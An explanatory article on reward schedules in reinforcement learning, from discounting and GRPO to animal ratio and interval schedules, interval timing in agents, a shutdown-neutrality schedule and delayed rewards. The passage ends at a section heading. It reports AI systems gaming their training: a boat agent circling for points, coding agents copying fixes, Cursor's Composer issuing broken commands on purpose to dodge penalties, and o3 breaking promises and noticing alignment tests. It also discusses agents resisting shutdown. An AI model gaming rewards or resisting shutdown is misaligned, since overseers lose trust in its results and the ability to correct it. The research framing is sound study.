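# Reward schedules in training learned agents: the timing, frequency and revocability of feedback

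## How rewards train an agent, and what can vary in their timing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a folder of computer code, and chooses each action using its policy, which today is usually a neural network. The training process scores an action, or a whole attempt at a task, with a number called the reward, to make that behaviour more or less likely in future. One attempt, from start to end, is an episode. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the large-scale use of reinforcement learning on language models to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. This training is now a central stage in building language models.

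Whoever trains an agent with rewards must decide what to reward, when and how often to give the reward, under what rule, and whether they may take it back. All of these choices shape the agent.

Many actions earn nothing on the spot: an early chess move matters only through the win or loss at the end. Learning therefore works with the return, the sum of the rewards that follow an action. Later rewards often count for less in that sum. A discount factor, written $\gamma$ (gamma) and lying between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future, so the return from step $t$ is

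$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Suppose the only reward is a 1 at step ten. From step one it is worth 0.39 if $\gamma$ is 0.9, 0.91 if $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the full 1 if $\gamma$ is 1. Nearly all language-model training uses 1, according to Yang and colleagues. That is safe because a model's answer always ends, whereas an endless stream of undiscounted rewards could add up to infinity. A lower value would shrink the final reward more for a long answer than for a short one and so favour brevity, an option that few people have explored.

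### From a reward to a change in behaviour

For each situation $s$, the policy gives every possible action $a$ a probability. Write this $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. Training looks for parameters that make the average return as high as possible. Nobody can try every possible episode, but a sample of episodes is enough to estimate which small change in $\theta$ would raise the average. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, work this out step by step. The probability of an episode is a product: the probabilities of the agent's own choices times those of the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms then drop out because they do not depend on $\theta$. What remains, after a refinement of the weights, is the policy gradient:

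$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

$J$ is the average return, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the episodes that the policy produces. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make action $a_t$ more likely in situation $s_t$. The weight $A_t$ is the advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual result from the same situation. For each update, or change to the parameters, the training program runs the policy to collect a batch of episodes, then makes each action more likely in proportion to its advantage, or less likely if the advantage is negative. An agent that passes a test nine times in ten has an advantage of about 0.1 when it passes, which gives a small push, while one that passes one time in ten has an advantage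 of 0.9 when it passes.

An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, and Shen and colleagues show that leaving those rewards out of the action's weight does not change the average training update. The probabilities of all possible actions sum to one, so a push of the same size on whichever action is chosen cancels out over many episodes. A penalty at step ten therefore counts only against the actions at steps one to ten.

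In a language model the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and an episode is a complete response. The reward is usually zero until the end, when a grader scores the whole response. A widespread method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, has the model write several answers to one prompt and compares their scores. If answer $i$ scores $R_i$, its advantage is

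$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

with $\mu$ the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the group's scores. Take eight answers, each worth 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If only one is right, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. If seven are right, each of them gets 0.38 and the single failure gets −2.65. A score of 1 thus has no fixed effect; its force depends on how the other attempts went. When all eight answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes almost nothing to learning, a weakness that *RePO* (2025) links to tasks that are far too easy or far too hard.

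GRPO then applies the same advantage to every token of the answer, so an excellent step and a pointless detour in the same successful answer both become more likely. Working out which earlier actions deserve the credit is called the credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky's work in 1961. Credit assignment gets harder as episodes get longer and rewards rarer.

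### A coding agent and its tests

A coding agent, for example, is a language model that works inside a software project by issuing commands. It might get a bug report and take ten steps, each many tokens long. At each step it reads a file, edits one, or runs a program. Automated tests then run on the project, and the reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. A week later, a human reviewer reads the change and may find a fault that the tests missed.

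Grading a model's code by running tests on it is common practice. In SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source projects, each problem has two sets of tests, according to OpenAI. One set fails until the bug is fixed, and the other checks that nothing else has broken. The model does not see the tests, and its change has to pass all of them.

The reviewer's discovery is realistic too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after adjusting for the maintainers' strictness (they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had merged). Some rejections concerned style, while others concerned bugs or damage to other code. A reward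 of 1 for passing the tests would therefore have been weak evidence of a good change. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after comments, so newer agents, or the same ones with feedback, might do better.

A fault that slips past the tests may be an honest mistake or the result of reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). An agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners earned points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where it could circle forever and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. A coding agent does the equivalent when it finds the official fix on the internet and copies it in. *The Verification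 Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) attributes ordinary false passes to gaps in the tests and hacks to the agent actively exploiting a shortcut. Both kinds of episode score 1, so the training update makes both kinds of behaviour more likely.

### Five properties of a reward

A designer could change the coding agent's reward in five ways while leaving the task alone.

Delay is the number of steps, or the amount of time, between an action and a reward that depends on it. If the decisive edit came at step three, the tests come seven steps later and the reviewer's verdict a week later. An agent that waits overnight for each program to finish may get its reward days after an action but only a few steps later, and the formula for the return counts only steps. Methods for handling late rewards mostly try to assign credit across those steps.

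Frequency is how many of an episode's steps bring a reward. If the tests ran after every step, with a small reward for each newly passing test, the reward would be dense, meaning it arrives at many steps. The original reward is sparse, meaning it arrives at few steps or only at the last. According to Yang and colleagues, a sparse reward is simple to specify and harder to hack but gives a weak signal, while dense rewards guide learning better, but each added reward is another thing the agent can exploit.

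A reward schedule is the rule that triggers a reward. For example, an agent might be rewarded when all the tests pass, for every fifth bug it fixes, or for the first fix after an hour has passed. The second rule depends on a count and the third on elapsed time. Psychologists call these ratio and interval schedules, and have long studied both in animals. The same agent doing the same work would be rewarded at quite different times under each rule.

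The chance that the work is checked at all can also vary. Tests take little enough compute to run on every episode. Expert review is more faithful to what people want and hard to game, but the Qwen Team notes that it cannot scale, so a reviewer can realistically read only some of the changes. If the reviewer reads one change in ten and deducts one point for a fault, the average penalty for a fault is a tenth of a point. Which episodes go unchecked matters as much as how many. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model on the reactions of real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they at first threw out any example in which the model issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue broken commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because those examples never brought a negative reward.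 The team fixed this by counting such examples as failures.

The remaining property is whether the reward is final or provisional. If the 1 from the tests is provisional, training uses it now but will correct it if better information arrives. Cancelling a reward is called revocation, and it can happen during the episode or after it. A negative reward later in the same episode offsets the earlier one before the policy changes. A correcting update after the episode has to counteract a change that the original 1 has already made to the policy.

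### Three points in time

The timing of a reward can mean three different things. One is the step to which the trainer assigns it in the record, which need not depend on when the result arrives. The tests may take twenty minutes to run, but the trainer still records the reward of 1 at step ten. If the reviewer traces the fault to step three, and the record still exists, the trainer can write a −1 at step three. Under the policy-gradient formula, that −1 counts against steps one to three and does not affect steps four to ten.

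The update that uses a reward may come long after the reward itself. Training programs usually collect a batch of episodes with one version of the policy before they change it. At Cursor, users respond within about an hour of an edit, and the company can release a new version of the model about every five hours. Jackson and colleagues value this speed because the model being trained is still nearly the same as the one that produced the edits. At that pace, a reviewer who took a week would be judging a policy more than thirty versions old.

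The last event whose timing can vary is the agent's own perception of the reward, if it ever perceives it. In ordinary reinforcement learning it usually doesn't. The model acts, the episode ends, a separate program works out the score, and an update alters the parameters. The next episode starts with a slightly different model that has no memory of the previous one. *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* contrasts this with the way people imagine dog training, where a dog gets a biscuit for sitting and sits again to get more. The essay likens reinforcement learning instead to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding from those that do. The breeding comparison goes a little too far, since an update adjusts a single network action by action and does not pick among whole animals, but it is right that the model never perceives the reward.

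Some agents perceive their rewards. Pignatelli and colleagues write that an agent "may perceive" the reward after each action, and where the agent sees only part of its environment, they include past rewards in the history the policy uses to choose actions. A coding agent that runs the project's own tests at step six also reads the results, which are an observation within the episode whether or not any reward later depends on them.

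A language model that never sees its score can still act on expectations about scoring. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved partway through its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, one set describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task and the other a grader that rewarded honesty. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after training on the task-completion documents and 9% after the honesty documents. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the supposed grader grew during training. The paper also notes that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing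 reward at all. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that o3's written reasoning on alignment tests mentioned being in such a test in 2% of samples at first and 20.6% later, although this stretch of training contained no alignment tasks.

A finding from animals should carry over to a language model if it depends on which behaviour the rewards strengthened. A finding that depends on the animal noticing when food arrived has no obvious counterpart, unless the designers put past rewards, or some visible sign of them, into the agent's input. For example, a rat that presses a lever tastes the pellet. The taste strengthens the pressing and also lets the rat know at once that a pellet has just come, so the next may be some way off. A habit of slowing down after each pellet plausibly needs that information. Rats and language models also differ when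 a reward is taken back. A rat notices when someone removes its food, but a correcting update happens between episodes, and the model perceives neither the original reward nor its cancellation.

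## Ratio and interval schedules, in animals and in trained agents

Most of what psychologists know about reward schedules comes from hungry rats and pigeons working alone in a box. The animal presses a lever or pecks at a disc, and a rule programmed into a machine determines which responses bring food. *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), by Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner, catalogued these rules, and psychologists still use the book's names for the four basic ones.

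A ratio schedule rewards an animal after a number of responses. On a fixed ratio of ten, every tenth press brings a pellet. On a variable ratio of ten, the number of presses required varies from pellet to pellet and averages ten. An interval schedule rewards the first response after a period of time has passed. On a fixed interval of 20 seconds, presses in the first 20 seconds after a pellet do nothing, and the first press after that brings the next pellet. On a variable interval of 20 seconds, the wait varies and averages 20 seconds. The timer only makes the pellet available, so the animal still has to press to get it.

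Early laboratories read the variable waits from a punched tape, which limited them to a short list of values. A computer can draw each wait at random, so the food has the same chance of becoming available in every second. Silveira, Siqueira and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling VI and VDRL feedback functions*, recommend this "random interval" because the time already waited does not help predict the time remaining.

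### What animals do

| Schedule | Rule for a rat | Similar rule for a coding agent | Usual pattern in animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Every tenth press pays | Every fifth bug fixed pays | A pause after each reward, then a fast, steady run |
| Variable ratio | Every tenth press pays, on average | Every fifth bug fixed pays, on average | Fast, steady responding with little pausing |
| Fixed interval | The first press after 20 seconds pays | The first fix after an hour pays | A pause, then faster and faster responding as the time approaches |
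| Variable interval | The first press after a wait averaging 20 seconds pays | The first fix after a wait averaging an hour pays | Moderate, steady responding |

Ferster and Skinner's recorders moved a pen up one notch at each response while the paper rolled on. Fixed-interval schedules produced a row of curves, each flat at the start and steep at the end, a pattern psychologists call the scallop.

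The schedule also affects how long animals keep responding after the food stops for good. They eventually stop, which psychologists call extinction, but this usually takes longer if food used to come only occasionally. People behave similarly. A gambler may put another coin into a slot machine that has paid nothing for an hour, but few people put a third coin into a vending machine that has just taken two and given them nothing.

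Animals respond faster on ratio schedules than on interval schedules, partly because of the rule itself and not only because they earn more food. To roughly match the food rates, experimenters pair two animals. One works on a ratio schedule, and each time it earns a pellet, a pellet becomes available to its partner on an interval schedule. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, cite three such experiments, published between 1970 and 1990, in which the ratio animals still responded faster.

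### Why ratio rules call for faster work

Some of this follows from simple arithmetic about what pays. Suppose that a reward is worth $r$, each response costs $c$ in effort, and the agent responds $b$ times a second. A ratio of $n$ pays $r/n$ per response on average, so the net gain per second is

$$b\left(\frac{r}{n} - c\right)$$

This is linear in $b$, so each extra response is worth as much as the last. If $r/n$ is more than $c$, the agent should respond as fast as it can. If $r/n$ is less than $c$, it should not respond at all. With $r = 1$ and $c = 0.01$, the agent should respond as fast as it can at a ratio of 99 and should not respond at a ratio of 101.

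On a random interval with mean $T$, the timer takes $T$ on average to make a reward available, and an agent that responds at random moments takes another $1/b$ to collect it. The net gain per second is therefore about

$$\frac{r}{T + 1/b} - cb$$

The first term can never rise above $r/T$, however fast the agent responds. Silveira and colleagues tested this formula for the reward rate, published by the psychologist William Baum in 1981, against simulations. They ran 500 one-hour sessions at every response rate from 0 to 200 a minute, on random intervals from 5 to 60 seconds. Baum's formula fitted better than three alternatives at every interval. It fitted equally well when the simulated responses came in bursts separated by breaks, because only the overall response rate mattered.

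Setting the slope of the net gain to zero gives the best response rate:

$$b^* = \frac{\sqrt{r/c} - 1}{T}$$

With $r = 1$, $c = 0.01$ and $T = 20$ seconds, the best response rate is 0.45 a second. The agent then makes ten responses per reward and collects a reward every 22 seconds, for a net gain of 0.0405 a second. If it doubles its rate, rewards come only one second sooner, the effort doubles, and the net gain drops to 0.038 a second.

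At 0.45 responses a second, a ratio schedule that requires ten responses per reward gives a reward about every 22 seconds, the same as the interval schedule. On the ratio schedule, though, doubling the response rate doubles the rewards and raises the net gain from 0.0405 to 0.081 a second. Two agents could respond and earn rewards at the same rates, and only the one on the ratio schedule would gain by speeding up.

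The interval formula assumes that the agent responds at random moments. An agent that remembers when it last responded can do a little better by spacing its responses evenly, because a reward is more likely to be waiting the more time has passed since the last response. In this example, one response about every three seconds is best and nets 0.043 a second. This fits the steady responding of animals on variable-interval schedules, which have no reason to slow down after being fed because one pellet's arrival doesn't help them predict when the next is due.

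Real animals do not press at infinite speed on ratio schedules, and they slow down as the ratio grows, which the straight line cannot explain. Niv and colleagues fix this by making haste itself costly. Their simulated rat repeatedly chooses an action (press the lever, poke its nose into the food tray, or do something else, such as groom) and also how long to take over it. An action that takes $\tau$ seconds costs a fixed amount plus $C_v/\tau$, so quick actions cost more. Slow actions have a cost too, since the rat could have been earning its average reward rate $\bar{R}$ in that time. The costs that depend on speed add up to $C_v/\tau + \bar{R}\tau$, and on ratio schedules the best choice is

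$$\tau^* = \sqrt{\frac{C_v}{\bar{R}}}$$

If the average reward rate quadruples, the formula implies that every action should take half as long, including actions that have nothing to do with food. Niv and colleagues use this to explain why hungrier rats do everything faster, even grooming. Food is worth more to a hungry rat, so each second of delay wastes more potential reward. Niv, Daw and Dayan had pointed out in *How fast to work* that earlier reinforcement learning models had no notion of vigour, and so could not explain why hungrier animals work harder.

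Adding a penalty for fast responding to the example above gives sensible speeds. With $C_v = 0.05$, the best rate is 0.9 responses a second on a ratio of ten and 0.4 on a ratio of twenty. The agent on the ratio of ten earns a reward every 11 seconds, but an agent on a random interval averaging 11 seconds has a best rate of only about 0.34. The gap between ratio and interval schedules therefore remains under a realistic penalty for effort, and the full model also reproduces it.

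The pause after each reward on a fixed ratio is harder to explain, because it delays every later reward without saving any presses. Discounting is one possible reason. With a discount factor of 0.99, the next reward is worth about 40% less when there are fifty presses still to go than it is at the last press, so spending a step on something else also loses about 40% less value. An agent that discounts the future should therefore do anything else worth doing straight after a reward, and should not pause if it has nothing else to do.

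### Fixed intervals and imperfect clocks

On a fixed interval, an agent with a perfect clock should respond once, at exactly $T$. Earlier responses take effort and earn nothing, while later ones delay the reward. With the same numbers as before, a single response every 20 seconds gives a net reward of 0.0495 per second. The agent's responding speeds up gradually only if its clock is imperfect.

Animals time intervals imprecisely. Rivest and Bengio (2011), in *Adaptive Drift-Diffusion Process to Learn Time Intervals*, put the typical error at about 15% of the interval, whatever its length, and note that animals usually start trying for the food when about 85% of the interval has passed. For a 20-second interval, the typical error is 3 seconds. An animal that waited until it judged that 20 seconds had passed would respond too early about half the time.

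How early the agent should start responding depends on how much reward a wasted response loses. In the running example, the reward rate is about 0.05 a second, so collecting a reward one second late loses 0.05, while responding too early loses 0.01. If the chance that the food is already there is $p$, responding now is better than waiting another second when $0.05p > 0.01(1-p)$, or when $p$ is above one in six. With a 3-second timing error, the chance reaches one in six when the agent's clock reads about 17 seconds. If that response fails, the agent should wait until there is again a one-in-six chance that the food has arrived since its last response. These waits get shorter, and by this rough calculation the responses come at about 17, 18.5, 19.4 and 20.1 seconds.

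This is a small scallop, and it requires only a penalty for wasted responses and a noisy clock. The start at 85% of the interval matches the animals only because of the numbers chosen. If the penalty were 0.05 per wasted response, the agent should wait until its clock read 20, and with no penalty it should start responding at once and never stop.

Niv and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not produce the scallop, because their simulated rat times its actions exactly. They expected adding noise to be simple. Rivest and Bengio's model has a noisy clock. A quantity rises from 0 after each reward, at a speed the model learns, so that it should reach 1 just as the next reward arrives. The model counts as responding whenever the quantity is above a threshold. It learned intervals of 1, 15, 90 and 360 seconds in fewer than 20 rewards each, and its average response curve had the shape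 of the animals' scallop.

Part of that success was built in, because Rivest and Bengio took the threshold of 0.85 and the noise of 0.15 from the animal data, which ensured that the curve would be centred on 85% of the interval. The model did learn the length of the interval for itself. The reward arrived whether or not the model responded, so these simulations show how an animal might time a reward, but leave open whether learning from rewards would lead an agent to produce a scalloped pattern of responses.

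### Whether trained agents keep time

To show any of this, a trained agent must first be able to tell how much time has passed. *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind study, tested this with a task that neuroscientists use on people and monkeys. The agent saw two flashes separated by a delay of between a sixth of a second and 1.7 seconds. It then had to wait as long as the delay before moving its gaze to a target, and earned a reward if its wait was close enough.

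An agent with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, learned the task almost perfectly and also handled delays it had not met in training. Activity in the network rose during the delay and fell back during the wait, like a counter running up and then down. A second agent had no memory and chose each action from the current picture alone. It also learned the task, but more slowly and less accurately. After the first flash it moved its gaze along a fixed path, so the position of its gaze at the second flash indicated how long the delay had been. It then turned onto another path that led to the target. Deverett and colleagues compare this to rats that learned to time an interval by going through a fixed routine of movements.

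An agent can also time a repeating interval with a repeating cycle of internal activity. In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent agent to watch a video and press a button on every fourth frame, with a reward of 1 for a correct press and a penalty of 1 for a wrong or missed one. After training, activity in its network rose and fell once every four frames, and the agent kept time equally well when the video was blank. The agent could not observe its rewards, so unlike a rat, an agent does not need to notice when the reward arrives to respond at regular intervals, as long as its network can keep time internally.

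In both studies the reward depended on getting the time right, so an agent had to find some way of timing. A fixed-interval schedule is more lenient, because responding too early simply goes unrewarded. *Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with the same leniency. An agent in a kitchen, a grid of at most five squares by three, has to put an onion in an oven, wait for the soup to cook, take it out and carry it to a counter. The oven's timer is hidden, so the agent can see that the oven is on but not how long it has been on or when the soup is ready. Trying to take the soup too early has no effect. Delivering the soup earns a reward of 1, and nothing else is rewarded.

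An agent in this kitchen can do no better than to try the oven at every step. Checking carries no penalty, and constant checking gets the agent the soup as soon as it is ready. Waiting longer would reduce the value of the reward through discounting. The agent also doesn't need to track time, because the same behaviour works whether the soup takes four steps or twenty-four.

The researchers could not tell from the reward whether an agent was timing the soup, so they measured its first oven check, the moment it starts an unbroken run of checks that ends with it taking the soup. A value of zero means the agent checked continuously from the moment the oven came on, and a value close to the cooking time suggests it had learned how long the soup takes. Isolated early checks do not count, so an agent with a high value may still have checked the oven once or twice before. The researchers also counted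 how many different sequences of moves an agent used while waiting. A single fixed routine would suggest the agent was using its movements as a clock, as DeepMind's memoryless agent did.

They trained three kinds of network on cooking times of 4, 6, 9, 12, 18 and 24 steps: a convolutional network with no memory, an LSTM (a standard recurrent network) and a CTRNN (a recurrent network modelled loosely on biological neurons). Each recurrent network came in small, medium and large sizes. Every version learned to deliver the soup in at least one training run.

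The memoryless agent checked the oven almost from the start at every cooking time. The medium and large recurrent agents waited, and began checking later when the soup took longer to cook. They also used many different sequences of moves while waiting, which suggests an internal clock. The LSTM agents began checking closer to the true cooking time than the CTRNN agents, but did not match it consistently. In animals, the average response time and the spread of responses both grow in proportion to the interval. No agent met both conditions.

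Constant checking would have earned the recurrent agents the same reward as waiting, and it is the easiest policy to learn from that reward. It is unclear why the agents with enough memory to time the soup learned to wait instead. The result does show that a trained agent can learn the length of a fixed interval even when no reward depends on knowing it. It is weak evidence that fixed intervals produce a scallop in agents, because the test lacks most of the conditions that should produce one. Checks carry no penalty, and the episode ends with the first soup, so the agent has no earlier reward to pause after.

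In a harder version of the kitchen, the agent can take the soup out at any time but earns the full reward only if it does so within a set margin of the right moment. Constant checking therefore ruins the soup. Agents of all three kinds learned this version. When the researchers removed the margin and required the exact step, every LSTM version still succeeded, no CTRNN agent did, and the memoryless agent succeeded in only one run. Agents that faced the strict rule from the beginning rarely learned anything, so the researchers first trained them with an oven that would not open early and gave them less reward for late soup.

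The same considerations apply to a coding agent deciding how often to check whether a long build has finished. It should check constantly if checking has no downside, but if each check uses up part of a limited budget of steps or tokens, it should wait until the build is probably done and then check more and more often. To do that, it needs a sense of how long builds take, which it would learn in training only if checking had a downside there.

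### When the reward stops

Intermittent reward makes animals persist for longer after the food stops. Whether it does the same to a trained agent depends on the learning method, and the usual methods differ in this respect.

An agent might keep a running estimate of the reward per response and respond as long as the estimate is above 0.05. Each unrewarded response lowers the estimate by 10%. If every response used to earn 1, the estimate starts at 1 and takes 29 unrewarded responses to fall below 0.05. If only one response in ten earned 1, the estimate starts at 0.1 and takes seven. This agent gives up sooner after intermittent reward, whereas animals give up later.

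A policy-gradient agent weights each update by the advantage, which is how much better or worse an outcome is than the agent's estimate of expected reward. When each reward is worth one point and rewards stop, an agent that was rewarded for every response gets an advantage of −1 on its first unrewarded response, which pushes it strongly away from responding. An agent that was rewarded for one response in ten gets an advantage of −0.1, and the push is a tenth as strong. Both pushes fade as the agents' estimates fall towards zero. If the two agents start out equally likely to respond, the one trained on intermittent reward should change less. Animals show the same pattern, but in the agent it arises from the size of the updates and not from anything the agent remembers.

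Under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the behaviour does not weaken when rewards stop altogether, because all the answers to a prompt then score the same. Only a penalty for responding would weaken it. A model that has finished training receives no more updates, so a habit it has learned cannot fade in this way, whatever reward schedule it was trained on.

An agent that can see its past rewards, such as a language model with its past scores in its context, could in principle reason its way to the persistence that animals show after intermittent reward. If every response used to be rewarded, a single failure shows that something has changed, but if each response had a one in ten chance of reward, a run of ten failures happens about a third of the time. The chance of an unbroken run of failures under the old rule falls below 1% only when the run reaches 44. Some psychologists explain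 animals' persistence along these lines.

Chronocooked contains no test of extinction, though one would be easy to add. Researchers could train agents in kitchens that rewarded every soup or one in ten, stop the rewards in both, continue the training, and count how many more soups each agent made. Comparing learning algorithms on that test would show which of these accounts holds.

### A schedule that pays for variety

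The schedules so far came from psychology, where researchers study the habits that schedules produce. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, an AI safety paper, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) instead designed a schedule to produce a habit they wanted. They are concerned that an advanced AI agent might resist being shut down if it came to prefer running for longer, and that one that preferred to stop early might misbehave to get itself shut down. They therefore want an agent with no preference about when it stops, but with clear preferences about how to use whatever time it has. They define preference by behaviour, so an agent that always picks one option over another prefers it, and an agent that picks at random has no preference between them.

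They train the agent on a long series of episodes in the same small grid. The agent can collect coins, and by pressing a button it can make the episode last eight steps instead of four. Each time it repeats an episode length that it has already chosen often in the series, the coins are worth less. In episode number $i$ of the series, a coin of value $v$ earns

$$\lambda^{\,N - \frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{v}{m}$$

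where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 (they use 0.9), $N$ is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, $k$ is the number of lengths on offer, and $m$ is the most that it could collect in an episode of this length. If the agent has chosen both lengths equally often, the exponent is zero and the multiplier is 1. Suppose instead that it has chosen the long episode ten times out of ten. The exponent for another long one is then 10 minus 5, and the multiplier is 0.59. For a short one the exponent is minus 5, and the multiplier is 1.69.

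The agent cannot tell which episode it is in or what it chose before, so it cannot alternate between the two lengths. Its best option is to choose each with equal probability. Over a series of 64 episodes, an agent that collects all it can earns about 19 by this formula if it always picks the long episode, and about 67 on average if it picks at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy that maximizes this reward chooses between the lengths with equal probability and collects as much as it can within each length.

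Ten agents trained on this reward schedule and ten on an ordinary one, each for 131,072 episodes. Neutrality is 1 for a fair coin flip between two lengths and 0 for always choosing the same length. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects given the length it chose. The agents on the new schedule scored 0.9945 for neutrality, roughly a 46–54 split or better, while the ordinary agents scored 0.199 and pressed the button nearly every time. Usefulness was 0.900 on the new schedule and 0.936 on the ordinary one, and both groups needed about as many episodes to learn.

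Dividing by $m$ keeps the two lengths equally attractive, but outside a toy grid nobody would know the right value of $m$. Thornley and colleagues tested what happens without the division, varying the value of one coin from a hundredth to a hundred times that of the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. At 0.5 the agent still picks its less favoured length about one time in nine. A lower $\lambda$ would penalise repetition more and widen the range of coin values that keeps neutrality above 0.5.

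The usefulness score somewhat overstates the method's performance, because it compares an agent only with others that ran for the same time. In the main example, the best coin is worth 2 in a short episode and 3 in a long one. An agent that chooses between the two lengths at random with equal odds and always collects the best coin available averages 2.5 and scores as perfectly useful, while an agent that always runs long gets 3. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that later experiments by Cullen and colleagues also measure performance relative to episode length. Those experiments used the same kind of reward to train neural networks, where Thornley and colleagues had used a simple table of probabilities. The networks reached nearly the best possible scores for both usefulness and neutrality, again in small grids.

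Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses randomly between trajectory lengths in training would accept shutdown in the real world. They reason that an agent indifferent between two lengths would not give anything up to make one more likely. This has not yet been demonstrated, and they call the argument somewhat speculative.

The schedule also depends on the agent not remembering its earlier choices. An agent that did remember them would do better by being predictable. By the formula, an agent that chose the long episode 32 times and then the short one 32 times would earn about 102, 50% more than the coin flipper, because the multiplier for the neglected length keeps growing until the agent chooses it. The reward would then train the agent to follow a plan across episodes. A language model might have that memory if it kept notes from one task to the next or had its earlier attempts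 in its context.

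## Delayed rewards

Delay is the number of steps between an action and the reward it caused. It often makes the best policy much harder to learn without changing it.

*Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, points out that people use "delayed reward" for two different problems. In the first, nobody can say what each action is worth. Chess moves are an example, so designers usually give the whole reward for the result of the game. This is a sparse reward, which the next section covers. In the second, every action has a clear reward that arrives late, as when a salesman earns a known commission on each sale but gets the money a month later. The second problem is simpler because only the timing is unusual.

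### When a delay changes the best policy

Suppose that every reward arrives exactly $k$ steps late. The agent earns $r_t$ at step $t$ but collects it at step $t+k$, where discounting shrinks it to $\gamma^{t+k} r_t$ instead of $\gamma^t r_t$. The whole return becomes

$$\sum_t \gamma^{t+k} r_t = \gamma^k \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

The delay multiplies the return of every policy by the same positive number, $\gamma^k$, so the best policy stays the same. This also holds partway through an episode, because rewards already earned but not yet delivered will arrive whatever the agent does next, and so add the same amount to every option.

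A cost can be counted at a later stage than the one that caused it, as long as it is discounted correctly. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, used this general principle to turn problems with several kinds of delay into ordinary problems without delay. Nath, Baranwal and Khadilkar (2021), in *Revisiting State Augmentation methods for Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Delays*, restate the consequence that the shifted problem has the same best policy, though its best return can differ.

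Discounting multiplies a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, which can be tiny. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.37 of its value, and one 1,000 steps away for about 0.00004. With 0.999, the fractions are 0.90 and 0.37. A learning method that uses raw rewards would make correspondingly tiny updates, but GRPO would not, because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any factor the whole group shares.

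The proof assumes that every reward eventually arrives. If rewards arrive three steps late and an episode ends after ten steps, the rewards for steps eight, nine and ten never count. If work takes any effort, the best policy then does no work after step seven. The trainer can prevent this by waiting for the last rewards before closing the episode's record.

Delaying rewards without delaying penalties equally can change which actions are worth taking. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, an action with an immediate penalty of 0.5 and a later reward of 1 is worth taking only if the reward arrives within 68 steps.

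For a delay to leave the agent's best choice unchanged, the most important condition is that the agent cannot influence the delay. Suppose a quick fix earns a reward of 1 after ten steps and a thorough one earns 1.5 after sixty. At a discount factor of 0.99 they are worth 0.90 and 0.82, so the agent should choose the quick fix. At 0.999 they are worth 0.99 and 1.41, so it should choose the thorough one. Adding a hundred-step wait for review to both would change neither choice.

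Researchers distinguish delays in rewards from delays in what the agent observes and in when its actions take effect, as *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL* (2026) does. Late observations can lower the best performance an agent can reach, however long it trains. Suppose that the right action depends on a switch that flips with probability 0.1 at every step. An agent that sees the switch's current state can be right every time, one that sees it a step late can be right 90% of the time, and one that sees it two steps late 82%. Nath and colleagues prove a similar result for delayed actions in a two-state environment, where the loss in performance shrinks to zero as the environment becomes fully predictable.

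Late observations also make planning harder. An agent that sees everything ten steps late, with four actions available at each step, may have to plan separately for each of about a million recent action sequences. In *Planning and Learning in Environments with Delayed Feedback*, Walsh, Nouri and colleagues (2007) prove that planning with late observations and rewards is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The difficulty comes from the observations, since an agent that sees its current situation can follow the policy it would use without delays.

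### Two ways to learn from a late reward

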